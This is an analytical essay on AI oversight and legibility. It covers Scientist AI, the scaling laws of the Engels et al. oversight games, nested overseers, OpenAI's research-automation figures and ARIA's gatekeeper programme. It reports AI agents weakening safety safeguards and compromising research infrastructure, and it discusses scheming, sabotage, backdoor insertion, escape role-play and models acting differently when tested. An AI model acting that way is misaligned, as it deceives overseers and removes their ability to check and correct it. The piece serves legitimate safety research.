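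But the boundary may be hard to draw. A commenter in the same LessWrong discussion describes two measurements of how long the brain takes to reabsorb a chemical messenger, one about 1 millisecond and the other about 10. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both numbers. He thinks one team made a false assumption about what it was measuring. Carlsmith replies that people can test this explanation once somebody suggests it. The commenter answers that if an AI reports a missing idea, he can usually check it, but if it says a paper looks fine, he cannot verify that nothing is missing.

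Legibility might fill this gap. Carlsmith distinguishes between judging a piece of work and judging the process that produced it. When people assess a human colleague's paper, they read it and also have reason to believe that its author was trying to get things right. They have much less evidence of this kind about an AI, which might be flattering them, cheating on the task or "scheming" (deliberately working against them in pursuit of power). A schemer could sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas. The best reason to want a legible system in this role is that, if people could read its world model and reasoning, they could look for sabotage directly instead of looking for traces of it in an argument they can barely assess.

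Legibility is much weaker protection against honest mistakes than against scheming. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI research agents could produce a convincing but catastrophically wrong safety case without scheming. When tasks are hard to supervise, both human and AI researchers make systematic errors that nobody detects. Agents that share weights and training data will also tend to make the same errors, so a hundred studies that agree may be little more evidence than one. A person can follow every step of a legible argument and still miss the error because they share the assumption that caused it.

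Sabotage may matter most in direct alignment work, which means making a particular AI system more aligned, for example by producing its training data. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, distinguishes this from empirical and conceptual research, and notes that the three kinds differ in how much damage a subtly misaligned worker could do. A saboteur doing direct work would shape the next system itself, which is why Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, pleads with developers not to let untrusted AI design its successors. The results of direct work can often be measured, as they were in Chen and colleagues' project, but a system could score well on a safety test and still have a hidden fault that the test does not cover. A legible worker would therefore have an advantage here even when the results are measurable.

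### Supervising the process

Stuhlmüller and Byun argue in Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) that legibility, so far a safeguard that lowers performance, could improve it on some tasks. Ought is a research organisation that has worked on AI for reviewing scientific literature. Their argument concerns two ways to train a system. People can supervise outcomes, rewarding whatever produces a good final result, or supervise the process, breaking the task into steps and judging whether each step makes sense.

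Training on outcomes tends to make a system opaque. MuZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, has a component that predicts what will follow from a move. Its designers trained all the components together to win games, so this one need not represent anything a person would recognise, even though it sounds like a legible world model. Training on process keeps the steps readable, because people have to understand a step to judge it.

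People already rely on process when they have no outcomes to learn from. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly in space because they understood the plan and its parts. Somebody deciding whether to take iron supplements can't wait a lifetime to see the results. A sensible process is to find the relevant studies, check whether each was a randomised trial on similar people, discard the bad ones and combine the rest. An AI could learn each of these steps from human examples and feedback.

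Stuhlmüller and Byun put alignment research in this category, along with government policy and forecasts over decades. The outcome that matters is whether a future system turns out to be safe, and by the time anyone knows, it may be too late to train on the answer. A developer who relies on outcomes must therefore substitute something quicker to measure, such as whether readers found the research convincing. As the system improves, it may learn to be convincing without being right. Supervising how the system does the research, instead of judging its results, avoids this particular problem.

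The argument is strong against a system trained only on the final results of alignment research, but an opaque system might instead learn good scientific judgement from tasks with quick results and apply it to tasks without them. The missing outcomes would then hardly limit it. People would have a capable opaque researcher whose conceptual work they could not verify, which is a safety problem but would not help a legible system compete. Process supervision also limits a system to steps that its supervisors can recognise as good, so it might discard an excellent idea because the reasoning looks strange.

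Ought acknowledges that training on outcomes has historically won. Computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems, which networks trained end to end later replaced. Once developers have a score, they can nearly always raise it by adjusting all of a system's parts together, and the parts soon lose their separate meanings. Vision and language had such scores, but conceptual alignment research has no comparable one, so the precedent may not apply to it. The precedent very probably does apply to the measurable research that Claude has done.

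Stuhlmüller and Byun also suggest that a legible system could protect its own legibility. One component would propose changes, and another would reject any that improved results but made a part incomprehensible. They admit that this would work only within a single system and would need a fairly clear line between comprehensible and incomprehensible parts. It would not stop a competitor from using outcome-based systems. More practically, they predict that if early advanced AI causes trouble, people will probably switch to process-based systems for the most important uses, provided that somebody has already learned how to build good ones. *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision* notes that the process-based approach has a newer name, "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The trained system seeks only approval for its current step, and the people giving approval think about the long-term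 consequences.

### Racing against opaque researchers

While legible systems work on alignment, rivals can use opaque ones to make AI more capable, and the third premise fails if those rivals get too far ahead. OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on this use of AI. It reported in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, some of which would take a skilled person a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent effort for every day of human work.

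An update followed in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its main estimates:

| Research tasks given to OpenAI's agents | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% in March, 46% in October |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% in March, 35% in October |
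| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79%, August to October |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25%, August to October |

At that pace, if a legible system took years to develop, opaque agents would already be doing most of the field's routine work by the time it was ready.

Faster rivals also increase the amount of computing that legibility requires. Suppose a company wants one unit of alignment research for every five units of capabilities research, and that progress in each depends only on computing power. With equally efficient systems, alignment would take about 17% of its research computing. If the alignment researchers were legible systems that needed ten times as much computing for the same work, the share would rise to 67%, and if they needed a hundred times as much, to 95%. If they needed only 38% more, the outsider's rough guess for models that keep their reasoning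 in text, the share would be about 22%. These figures are too high where most of the computing goes into running experiments, since legibility increases only the computing used by the researcher itself. Still, they suggest that models with readable reasoning could keep up in a race, while sparse networks could not.

One reply to the objection is that capabilities research is not yet running by itself, though this reply gets weaker as OpenAI's figures rise. Those figures describe the tasks its staff chose to hand over, and OpenAI warns that a change in those choices could account for part of the rise. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. An agent can finish half its assignments unaided and still leave people to decide what is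 worth investigating.

Carlsmith offers a more durable argument. AI systems that cheat on tests and flatter their users slow capabilities research as well as alignment research, so companies have a commercial reason to solve these problems. But he accepts that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate, as a LessWrong commenter argues, because developers can measure success in revenue and can recover from a failed experiment. They might not get a second chance if an attempt to align a superintelligence fails.

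Opaque systems could also do safety research. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher could be an automated alignment researcher too. The working weeks its staff contributed to safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, which OpenAI attributes to new hires, transfers and the aftermath of a security incident in July. Using opaque systems for alignment research helps that research, but it undercuts the idea of reserving the role for legible systems, since opaque ones already fill it. A legible system would have to displace them by being easier to trust. OpenAI supplied some evidence for that case in October, when it reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI.

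Companies may not make the switch, or even spend much of their AI labour on alignment, since a powerful automated researcher will have many profitable uses. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* points out that plans at Google DeepMind and Anthropic depend on using AI systems to align later ones, and raises the question of whether companies will commit the resources when the time comes.

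The remaining reply is to slow the race down. Carlsmith thinks that even if alignment research were successfully automated, restraint would still be badly needed, because rushing the research while AI rapidly improves itself would be extremely dangerous. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that he expects and hopes for voluntary slowdowns until companies agree on shared safety standards (quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*). OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in the summer after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

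It is hard to gain time by restricting one kind of system. In August, OpenAI placed further security restrictions on its Astra model because of its possible hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI tracked fell by 59%. Researchers moved much of it to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop, so the total hardly changed. To give legible researchers the time they need, a slowdown would have to cover the computing power itself, or at least every model that could make good use of it.

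## Can a less capable legible system oversee a more capable opaque one?

An overseer checks another AI system's work or proposed actions, and raises the alarm or blocks them when something is wrong. In a fixed-standard role, such as running a lift, legibility mainly costs money, but an overseer also has to keep up with the system it checks. Suppose a legible system needs a hundred times as much computation as an opaque one to reach the same level of ability. If a company spends equal amounts on training a legible overseer and an opaque product, the overseer will be only as capable as an opaque system trained on a hundredth of the budget. It is hard to imagine a company closing that gap by spending a hundred times as much on the overseer as on the product.

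Legibility therefore makes the overseer less capable than the system it oversees. The size of the gap depends on what people want to be able to read. A model that reasons in readable text may be only slightly behind its opaque rivals, while a sparse network would be years behind. The gap matters most if the overseen system is trying to deceive the overseer. An honest system can help by explaining its work, but a dishonest one can use its extra ability against the overseer, which makes oversight a contested role.

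### Oversight as a game

To estimate how much a capability gap matters, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between two players. They call the overseer the Guard and the system trying to get past it the Houdini. Each player has an Elo rating, the kind of score that chess players have, and the difference between the ratings gives the chance of winning:

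Guard's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d* ÷ 400))

Here *d* is the Houdini's rating minus the Guard's. If the ratings are equal, the Guard wins half the time. A Guard 400 points behind wins one game in eleven, and one 800 points behind wins about one in a hundred.

These ratings measure skill at one particular game. For general ability, the researchers used a separate rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. They then proposed a curve with three parts that converts general ability into skill at a game:

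- **A floor.** Below a certain level, extra ability makes no difference, because the player cannot really play. A toddler loses every game of chess.
- **A rising part.** Skill then increases in a straight line. The slope of the line is the number of points of skill that each point of general ability brings.
- **A saturation level.** Above a second level, extra ability makes no difference again. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however clever they are.

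They tested this on a simple counting game in which players take turns adding one to four to a running total, and the first to reach 21 wins. Language models wrote programs to play it, and their ratings roughly followed the predicted curve.

The saturation level could greatly help legible overseers. If both players' skill at a task levels off at a point that a legible system can reach, an opaque system gains nothing by being more capable, and oversight becomes a fixed-standard role. For example, a small, simple program can check a formal proof that only a highly capable system could have found, and a more capable checker would do no better. But if only the overseer's skill levels off, the overseen system will pull further ahead as it becomes more capable.

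### Four oversight games

Engels and colleagues then had language models of different abilities play four games against each other.

In the party game Mafia, one player is secretly the Mafia and eliminates the others one by one. The Guards are the five villagers, who try to identify the culprit through discussion and vote someone out each day. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and the Guard judges who is right. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini adds hidden behaviour to a working program and the Guard inspects the code for tampering. Wargames is a role-play set in a fictional AI company. One model plays an AI trying to escape, another plays the monitor that has to stop it, and a third narrates and decides whether the AI got out.

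| Game | How skill changes with general ability | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Guard's rises, Houdini's stays flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Both rise, the Guard's faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Guard's is nearly flat, Houdini's rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guard's rises, Houdini's is mostly flat | 9.4% |

The success rates are calculated from the fitted lines, not counted from actual games. They assume that the Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability and that the Guard can use the best number of intermediate overseers. On Chatbot Arena, a 400-point gap means people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times in eleven.

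Debate has the highest success rate, at 51.7%, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so this is hardly oversight. The success rates of 9% to 14% in the other games do reflect some skill, because a random player almost never wins them, but they are still far too low for a high-stakes role. The researchers compare them with the American safety standard for nuclear reactors, which allows less than one chance in 10,000 of core damage a year.

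The slopes are more encouraging, because in Debate and Wargames stronger Houdinis did little or no better than weak ones, and the result depended mostly on how good the Guard was. A legible overseer in such a game would still have to become good enough, but it would not fall further behind each time opaque systems improved. The low success rate in Wargames presumably means the game is hard for the monitor whichever model plays the AI.

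The slopes are most worrying in Backdoor Code, where general ability helps the Houdini much more than the Guard. But the more capable Houdinis did better because they more often produced a backdoor that worked, not because they hid it better. Guards caught working backdoors about as often whichever model had written them. Even the strongest Houdinis beat the weakest Guards only slightly more than half the time. The 10.0% estimate therefore seems to depend on extending the fitted lines beyond the models tested.

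Such games are weak evidence about real oversight, as the researchers acknowledge. The models were deceptive because they were instructed to be, and a system that had learned to deceive in training might behave differently. Role-playing an AI's escape in a story is also very different from a real escape. Many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a human programmer.

All the Guards were ordinary opaque language models, so the games show how a capability gap affects oversight but not what legibility would add. Its main benefit might be to give people a reason to trust the overseer, but Engels and colleagues assume that the Guard is trustworthy.

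### Chains of overseers

If the capability gap is too large for direct oversight, developers might split it into smaller ones. A trusted weak system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Each step is easier than bridging the whole gap at once, but every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

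Suppose that each player gains one point of skill for every point of general ability, and that the system to be overseen has 400 more points of general ability than the first overseer.

In a game that is equally hard for both sides, the first overseer also has a skill deficit of 400 points. If it attempts the whole jump, it succeeds 9.1% of the time. Adding one intermediate overseer splits the jump into two steps of 200 points. Each succeeds 24.0% of the time, and both succeed only 5.8% of the time.

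Now suppose the game gives the overseer a 400-point lead in skill when general ability is equal. Against a system 400 points more capable, the overseer is then level, and a single step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, each covering half the capability gap, the overseer leads by 200 points in skill at each. It wins each step 76.0% of the time and both 57.7% of the time.

| Number of steps | Game equally hard for both sides | Game that cancels the overseer's deficit |
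|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% |

Intermediate overseers help only in the second case, and even there a third step lowers the chance of success. A slight advantage for the overseer isn't enough to make a second step worthwhile. If the game favoured the overseer by 100 points, one step would succeed 15.1% of the time and two steps 13.0%. At 200 points, two steps would do only slightly better than one, succeeding 25.0% of the time instead of 24.0%. Adding overseers to a chain would help developers less than finding tasks where checking is much easier than cheating.

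A chain of overseers that starts with a legible system probably won't stay legible. If legible systems cannot reach the higher levels of ability, the later overseers must be opaque, and people would trust them only because an earlier overseer had approved them. An early mistake could then affect every overseer after it. Using only legible overseers would avoid this, but the chain would end at the most capable legible system available, which might be far less capable than the system that needs overseeing.

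Developers would also have to repeat the process for each new generation of AI. If each attempt has a probability *p* of failing disastrously, and there is one attempt every *τ* years, the chance of still being in control after *t* years is (1 − *p*)^(*t*/*τ*). With a 10% risk every six months, the chance falls to a half in about 3.3 years. With a 1% risk, it takes about 34 years, so even an overseer that succeeds 99% of the time could easily fail within a human lifetime.

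Weaker overseers may be more useful when failures are recoverable. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) used them to keep a stronger agent close to a chosen long-run rate of observed violations, though keeping to such a rate does not rule out a single undetected disaster.

### Scientist AI

Engels and colleagues assume a trustworthy overseer, and Scientist AI is the most complete design for one. It comes from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio. In an April 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio described two problems with the monitors that AI companies use now. A small monitor may be too weak to catch a clever agent, and a large language model, which he compared to a prison guard who can be corrupted, may be no more trustworthy than the agent it monitors.

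Bengio thinks ordinary training gives AI systems goals nobody chose. They first learn to imitate human writing, which may give them human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward them for results or for pleasing people, which can teach them to deceive. Scientist AI is supposed to avoid both problems. Its central part is a predictor, a neural network that takes a statement in ordinary language and estimates the probability that it is true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how it would work.

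The first step is to separate facts from claims. Software would label most of the training text as something somebody said, with details such as the source and date, and use a different wording for direct measurements, proven theorems and the results of running programs. If a thousand web pages say the Earth is flat, the predictor learns only that a thousand pages say so. It then has to explain why they say so, and its candidate explanations must include that the Earth is flat. A group of people with a false belief is a much better explanation, because it also fits the rest of the data. This way, the predictor should learn to estimate whether a claim is true even in subjects such as politics and psychology, where there are few established facts to learn from.

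The second step is to train the predictor only to explain a fixed collection of past data, without ever rewarding it for the consequences of its answers. This rules out even a reward for accurate future predictions, because a system that sought such a reward might lie now to obtain more computing power, or try to make the world simpler and so easier to predict. Developers may record what happens after the predictor is in use and add it to the data for a later version, but they must not choose between versions based on the effects of their predictions. Bengio compares the result to a climate model, which gives the same forecast whether people respond to it wisely or foolishly.

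The third step is to use the predictor as a guardrail, a system that estimates the harm of another system's proposed action and can block it. The predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm if the action goes ahead and if it does not. The guardrail blocks the action if going ahead would raise the log-odds of the harm by a chosen threshold or more. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that the harm happens to the chance that it doesn't.

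With a threshold of 1, for example, the guardrail would allow an action that raised the risk from 0.1% to 0.2%, an increase of 0.69 in the log-odds. It would block one that raised the risk from 0.1% to 1%, an increase of 2.3. The scale measures proportional changes, so a rise from one in a million to ten in a million is also an increase of 2.3. Bengio says society should set the threshold for each kind of harm.

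People would describe the harm in ordinary language. Some other designs, such as the gatekeeper proposed by the British research agency ARIA, rely on formal specifications, but Bengio thinks nobody can write a mathematical formula for harm to people and societies. If a description is ambiguous, the predictor should give weight to each meaning and become less certain, which makes the guardrail more likely to block the action.

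The rule works only where blocking is the safe option. Bengio and colleagues say that cases where holding back is itself risky need separate analysis. Many reserved roles carry that risk, since delay can cause harm in a hospital or a power station.

### What the proof covers

The July 2026 paper contains a proof that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, even behind its own guardrail, would raise the risk of the specified harm by more than a set limit. Their result is:

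probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

To define *R*, they imagine sorting all the predictors that could exist before training into bands by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. *C* is the largest factor by which training could increase that share.

They argue that *R* is tiny because a serious harm, such as an AI escaping human oversight, would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users to harm them all severely. That would take 10,000 mistakes, all in the same direction. If only 1% of predictors made any given one of these mistakes and the mistakes were independent, only 1 in 10^20,000 predictors would make all of them. They argue that *C* is also small because training never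 receives any signal about consequences, so nothing steers it toward the rare predictors that are dangerous.

The figure for the chatbot is an illustration, and probably a very optimistic one. A neural network's mistakes often have a common cause. One wrong idea about which advice is harmful could produce all 10,000 misjudgements. The theorem does not require the mistakes to be independent, but without independence it is much harder to say how small *R* is. Nobody can calculate *R* or *C* in practice. Experiments could show that *R* is too large, by finding many dangerous predictors with similar levels of error, but not that it is small enough. Given a limit on *C*, the proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends almost entirely on whether *R* and *C* are small.

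The proof also leaves a lot out:

- deliberate misuse by people
- inputs that somebody has designed to trick the predictor
- several predictors interacting with each other
- agents built on top of the predictor
- hazards that the training data do not reveal
- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

The last of these is the central problem for a less capable overseer. The proof addresses whether the overseer has hidden goals, not whether it is good enough at the job, which is what the games that Engels and colleagues studied test. An honest guardrail can still report that a dangerous plan is safe if it is too weak to understand the plan. In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), Iulian Serban, who directs its research and development, calls Scientist AI the ideal solution for monitoring frontier systems, a much stronger claim than the proof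 supports.

Bengio's partial answer is that the predictor would also estimate how reliable its own probabilities are, and the guardrail could reject any proposal for which they were too uncertain. A weak overseer that estimated its reliability accurately would then block safe proposals more often than it approved dangerous ones. But as the overseen system became more capable, more of its proposals would be beyond the overseer's understanding, and the guardrail would block more of them, including many good ones. Operators would have a growing reason to raise the threshold for blocking or replace the guardrail. The method also protects people only when the predictor detects that its probabilities are unreliable.

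Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a completely adversarial contest is hopeless, because no guardrail is perfect and a clever enough opponent will find a mistake in it. He considers a guardrail on somebody else's agent useful but temporary. His long-term solution is to train the agent and the guardrail together, so that the agent never learns to exploit the guardrail's mistakes.

### Honest but only partly legible

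Scientist AI is designed mainly to be honest, which is different from being legible. A system is honest if its answers match its conclusions, whether or not anyone can follow how it reached them. The predictor would be an ordinary large neural network, and its developers don't propose to make its internal workings readable, so its world model would be as opaque as any other network's.

Its reasoning would be partly legible. The predictor can give a quick answer without explanation, or it can use an additional component, the Explainer, which suggests relevant statements in ordinary language. The predictor then estimates the probability of each statement and combines these estimates into its answer. The statements should be more informative than an ordinary chain of thought, because they contribute to the answer and training penalises probabilities that contradict each other. A person checking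 a blocked action could see which statements led to the decision and dispute any of them.

Bengio and colleagues admit that the network might still contain beliefs it cannot put into words, and that the design only partly solves the SmartVault problem. The vault's owner could ask whether the diamond is still there, using the form of words reserved for facts, instead of asking what somebody watching the footage would say. But the predictor would have learned that form mainly from mathematics, programs and scientific data. The researchers hope it will mean the same thing in questions about thieves or human intentions. They present this as an assumption to test, and it is close to the one the SmartVault example was designed to challenge.

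Another approach is to leave the capable system opaque and translate what is happening inside it. If that worked well, the overseer could read a plan from the system that made it and would not have to be clever enough to reconstruct it. But people would first need a way to tell a faithful translation from one that only sounded right, which is the unsolved problem of the SmartVault's reporter.

### Cost and timing

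Bengio doesn't expect Scientist AI to cost significantly more to train than an ordinary model of the same size. It would use the same kinds of network and training techniques and much of the same data, but with a different objective and different labels. He thinks it could even be more capable, because a system that learns what causes what should cope better with unfamiliar situations. If he is right, the legible system need not be less capable than the opaque one, and most of the difficulties above would be much smaller.

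Using it as a monitor would still be expensive. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, suggested that a company would need about twice as much computing, since it would have to build both the original model and an equally capable overseer. Bengio agreed that this was roughly right, but said that a guardrail might need less than a full model because predicting harm is more specialised. That may be true of familiar harms, but predicting the effects of a novel plan in biology or computer security seems to require most of what the planner knows.

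Nobody has yet tested the claim about cost at scale. LawZero plans to train small models (under about 10 billion parameters) and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It also plans to train existing open models further with the new objective, which is much cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantee. Bengio reported that even a little extra training of any kind lowers most open models' scores on standard tests, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those tests. This makes it hard to tell whether further training with the new objective reduces ability because of the objective itself.

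Wiblin doubted that the method would produce more capable models, since AI companies would presumably be investing in it if it did. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that the companies were too busy competing with each other to consider a different approach. Both explanations could be true, but they are not evidence that the method works.

Money is a more definite obstacle. By April 2026, LawZero had raised about US$35 million from philanthropists, and Bengio said training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. The money will help pay for a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada (Soltys, 2026). It should be enough for the proof of concept Bengio wants, but not for an overseer as capable as the best commercial models. He hopes good results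 will persuade companies or governments to pay for one.

The podcast's summary, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80000_Hours, 2026), notes critics' objection that frontier AI is advancing so quickly, and costs so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* still described it as something researchers were building. Bengio's reply is to produce something useful at every stage, starting with a rough guardrail that probably won't meet the conditions of the proof. If companies added it to their existing monitors, it might reduce the risk enough to gain time for a better version. He also says even a 1% chance of catastrophe justifies trying an approach that may fail.

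This seems a good argument for funding the research, but it is less reassuring about the near future, because the first versions will be small and have the largest capability gap. Bengio expects them to appear first in high-risk fields, where customers care most about reliability. He agreed with Wiblin that banking and the military were natural places to start, which is close to the proposal to reserve legible systems for high-stakes roles.

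### From predictor to agent

An old objection to systems that only make predictions is that customers want agents, which can carry out tasks by themselves. In the July paper, Bengio and colleagues reply that ordinary, auditable software could carry out the tasks. It could search databases, run programs and consult the predictor about each step, while the predictor would still have no goals.

Bengio now wants to build an agent from the predictor itself. A user could ask how likely an action is to achieve a goal without causing harm, and the system could choose the action with the highest probability. The same network would propose actions and judge their safety, and its training would keep it from pursuing plans where its safety judgements were uncertain. He believes that guarantees like those for the predictor can cover such an agent, but the July proof does not cover it.

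If a legible agent were as capable as its opaque rivals and cost no more, developers could use it everywhere and would not need to reserve it for a few important jobs. But it would need training on the scale of the leading commercial models, which Bengio says his nonprofit, LawZero, cannot afford. Until somebody pays for that training, LawZero can probably offer at most a guardrail that monitors another developer's more capable agent.

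Bengio calls using untrusted AI systems to design their successors "the most crazy, dangerous bet", and thinks AI companies are on course to make it. A deceptive system could put hidden flaws into its successor's code, which may be too complicated for people to read in full. Tests may not reveal the deception, because advanced models can often tell when they are being tested. In a chain of overseers, the first failure to catch such a deception would compromise every later step, even if the estimated odds of success were good.

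Companies may nevertheless prefer the most capable overseer to the most trustworthy one. In the same interview, Wiblin said that, as far as he could tell from Anthropic's documents, the company had tried several monitors for its Mythos model and chosen Mythos itself because it was better at the job. He thought even a much less intelligent monitor would have the advantage of being independent, and Bengio agreed. If Wiblin read the documents correctly, a company that takes the risk of deception seriously has already chosen an opaque overseer over a less capable one.

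## Can legible systems run and defend critical infrastructure?

One way to help a weak overseer is to make the system that proposes a plan also prove that the plan is safe, because even a small, simple program can check a proof. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this idea with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could run systems such as power grids with mathematical guarantees of safety, but it now concentrates on defending software against hackers.

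### The gatekeeper

David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, called his design a "gatekeeper". Unlike Scientist AI's guardrail, it needs a mathematical description of the risk. In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), he proposed trying gatekeepers in several areas, including balancing electricity grids.

On a grid, supply has to match demand from second to second. If it doesn't, the frequency of the current drifts from its normal value, which is 50 hertz in Britain, and a large enough drift can cause blackouts. A controller prevents this by telling power stations and batteries when to raise or lower their output. With invented numbers for a small grid, the gatekeeper would work like this:

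1. People write a mathematical model of the grid, with help from AI. In this model, passing clouds and other disturbances shift the frequency by at most 0.05 hertz each second, and the batteries can shift it back by up to 0.1 hertz. Human experts audit the model, because every later step relies on it.
2. People specify the acceptable risk. Here, the frequency must never leave the range from 49.5 to 50.5 hertz.
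3. Developers train a neural network to control the batteries.
4. An AI system searches for a certificate, which is an argument that this controller meets the specification in this model. A small trusted program checks the argument.

One possible certificate is the narrower range from 49.8 to 50.2 hertz. The checker must confirm that the controller's response would bring any frequency in this range to between 49.85 and 50.15. The next disturbance can move it by at most 0.05 hertz, so it stays between 49.8 and 50.2. The same reasoning applies to every later second. An engineer can follow this argument without knowing why the network selects one battery over another.

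Real disturbances have no firm upper limit, so Dalrymple wanted specifications that cap the probability of harm, counting only harm that would not have happened if the controller had done nothing. A guarantee of this kind needs a time limit, because the chance of harm grows over longer periods. If a disturbance larger than 0.05 hertz has one chance in a billion of happening each second, the chance of one is below 1 in 10,000 over a day but about 3% over a year.

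Dalrymple also wanted a backup controller, which would do the job less well but stay safe in a wider range of conditions. It would take over whenever the system could not verify that the main controller was safe. A monitor would compare measurements from the real grid with the model and warn operators if the two began to differ.

Only parts of this arrangement are legible. People can read the grid model and the specification, and they can check the output, but the network's reasoning and any world model it has learned remain opaque.

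Dalrymple expected sceptics to doubt that such a system could compete. They would say that nobody can specify safety in the real world, that training a controller to provably meet a specification would cost too much, and that the economy would adopt mainstream AI anyway. He planned to answer them with demonstrations in which the certified controller would beat uncertified ones on both performance and resilience, and at least one organisation would use such a system in its everyday operations.

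He did not think safeguarded AI had to match unrestricted AI everywhere. He hoped countries and companies would agree to use the most advanced AI only inside systems with such guarantees, until those systems could defend humanity against rogue AI. In his game-theoretic model, they could rationally agree to this if the restriction lasted less than 15 years and still gave them more than 5% of unrestricted AI's potential value during that time. Such a large loss would be tolerable only because everyone had accepted it.

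### The change of course

ARIA had set aside £18 million for one organisation to do the machine-learning work, including training AI systems to write models of the world, find proofs and act as verifiable controllers. In November 2025 it cancelled that part of the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities he had planned to fund, and that he would probably have turned down every applicant.

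Nora Ammann, who succeeded him as director, published a new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI was progressing faster, which led the programme to move the £18 million into tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. The second is that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead.

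ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for uses such as power grids and supply chains, and switched to cybersecurity. Its *Safeguarded AI* programme page adds that AI progress has falsified the hypothesis that high-risk, dual-use AI (useful for both good and harm) might not be made openly available. A gatekeeper protects people only from the AI system it is attached to, so if attackers can get a dangerous model without one, it makes more sense to strengthen their likely targets.

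The change does not show that gatekeepers fail, because ARIA stopped before anyone had built and tested a full one on a working grid, though the small first-phase projects could run to completion. But the 5% argument depended on an agreement that ARIA no longer expects in time. Without that agreement, a safeguarded controller has to compete for customers against unrestricted rivals, and it could not win them with a twentyfold handicap.

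Dalrymple favoured a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration. A firewall is a program that controls what can enter a network, and formal verification means producing a machine-checked proof that something meets a written specification. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent their signals over dedicated wires, but many now use the internet, where attackers can reach them. Operators can add a firewall without replacing the old equipment behind it, which matters in a power station that cannot shut down for a software upgrade.

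In May 2026, ARIA invited proposals for verified components of this kind. It has since put £22 million into eight projects, whose targets range from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

### Opaque authors, checkable products

In the new hybrid plan, an opaque AI system writes a program and a proof that the program meets its specification, and a small trusted checker accepts or rejects the proof. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the call for cybersecurity proposals, summarizes the idea as "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". People need to understand the specification, but they don't need to understand the AI system or trust its motives.

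This changes the competition between legible and opaque systems, because an opaque system can now produce a legible product. When a utility has to choose between a sparse, readable network and an opaque one, every advance in opaque AI makes the readable network look worse. But the same advance lowers the cost of producing a verified firewall, because a better opaque system finds proofs faster.

The main obstacle to formal verification has always been the labor it requires. ARIA cites seL4, a small operating system core that keeps other programs separate from each other. Verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, or roughly a line and a half per person per working day. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years, and ARIA notes that the effort has usually scaled poorly with size.

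AI has already reduced this cost. In a 2025 test that ARIA cites, general-purpose language models received 12,504 formal specifications and had to write programs that met them, with proofs that they did. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, three languages for writing verified code. The checker rejects invalid proofs, so a failed attempt wastes computing time but doesn't put a faulty program into service.

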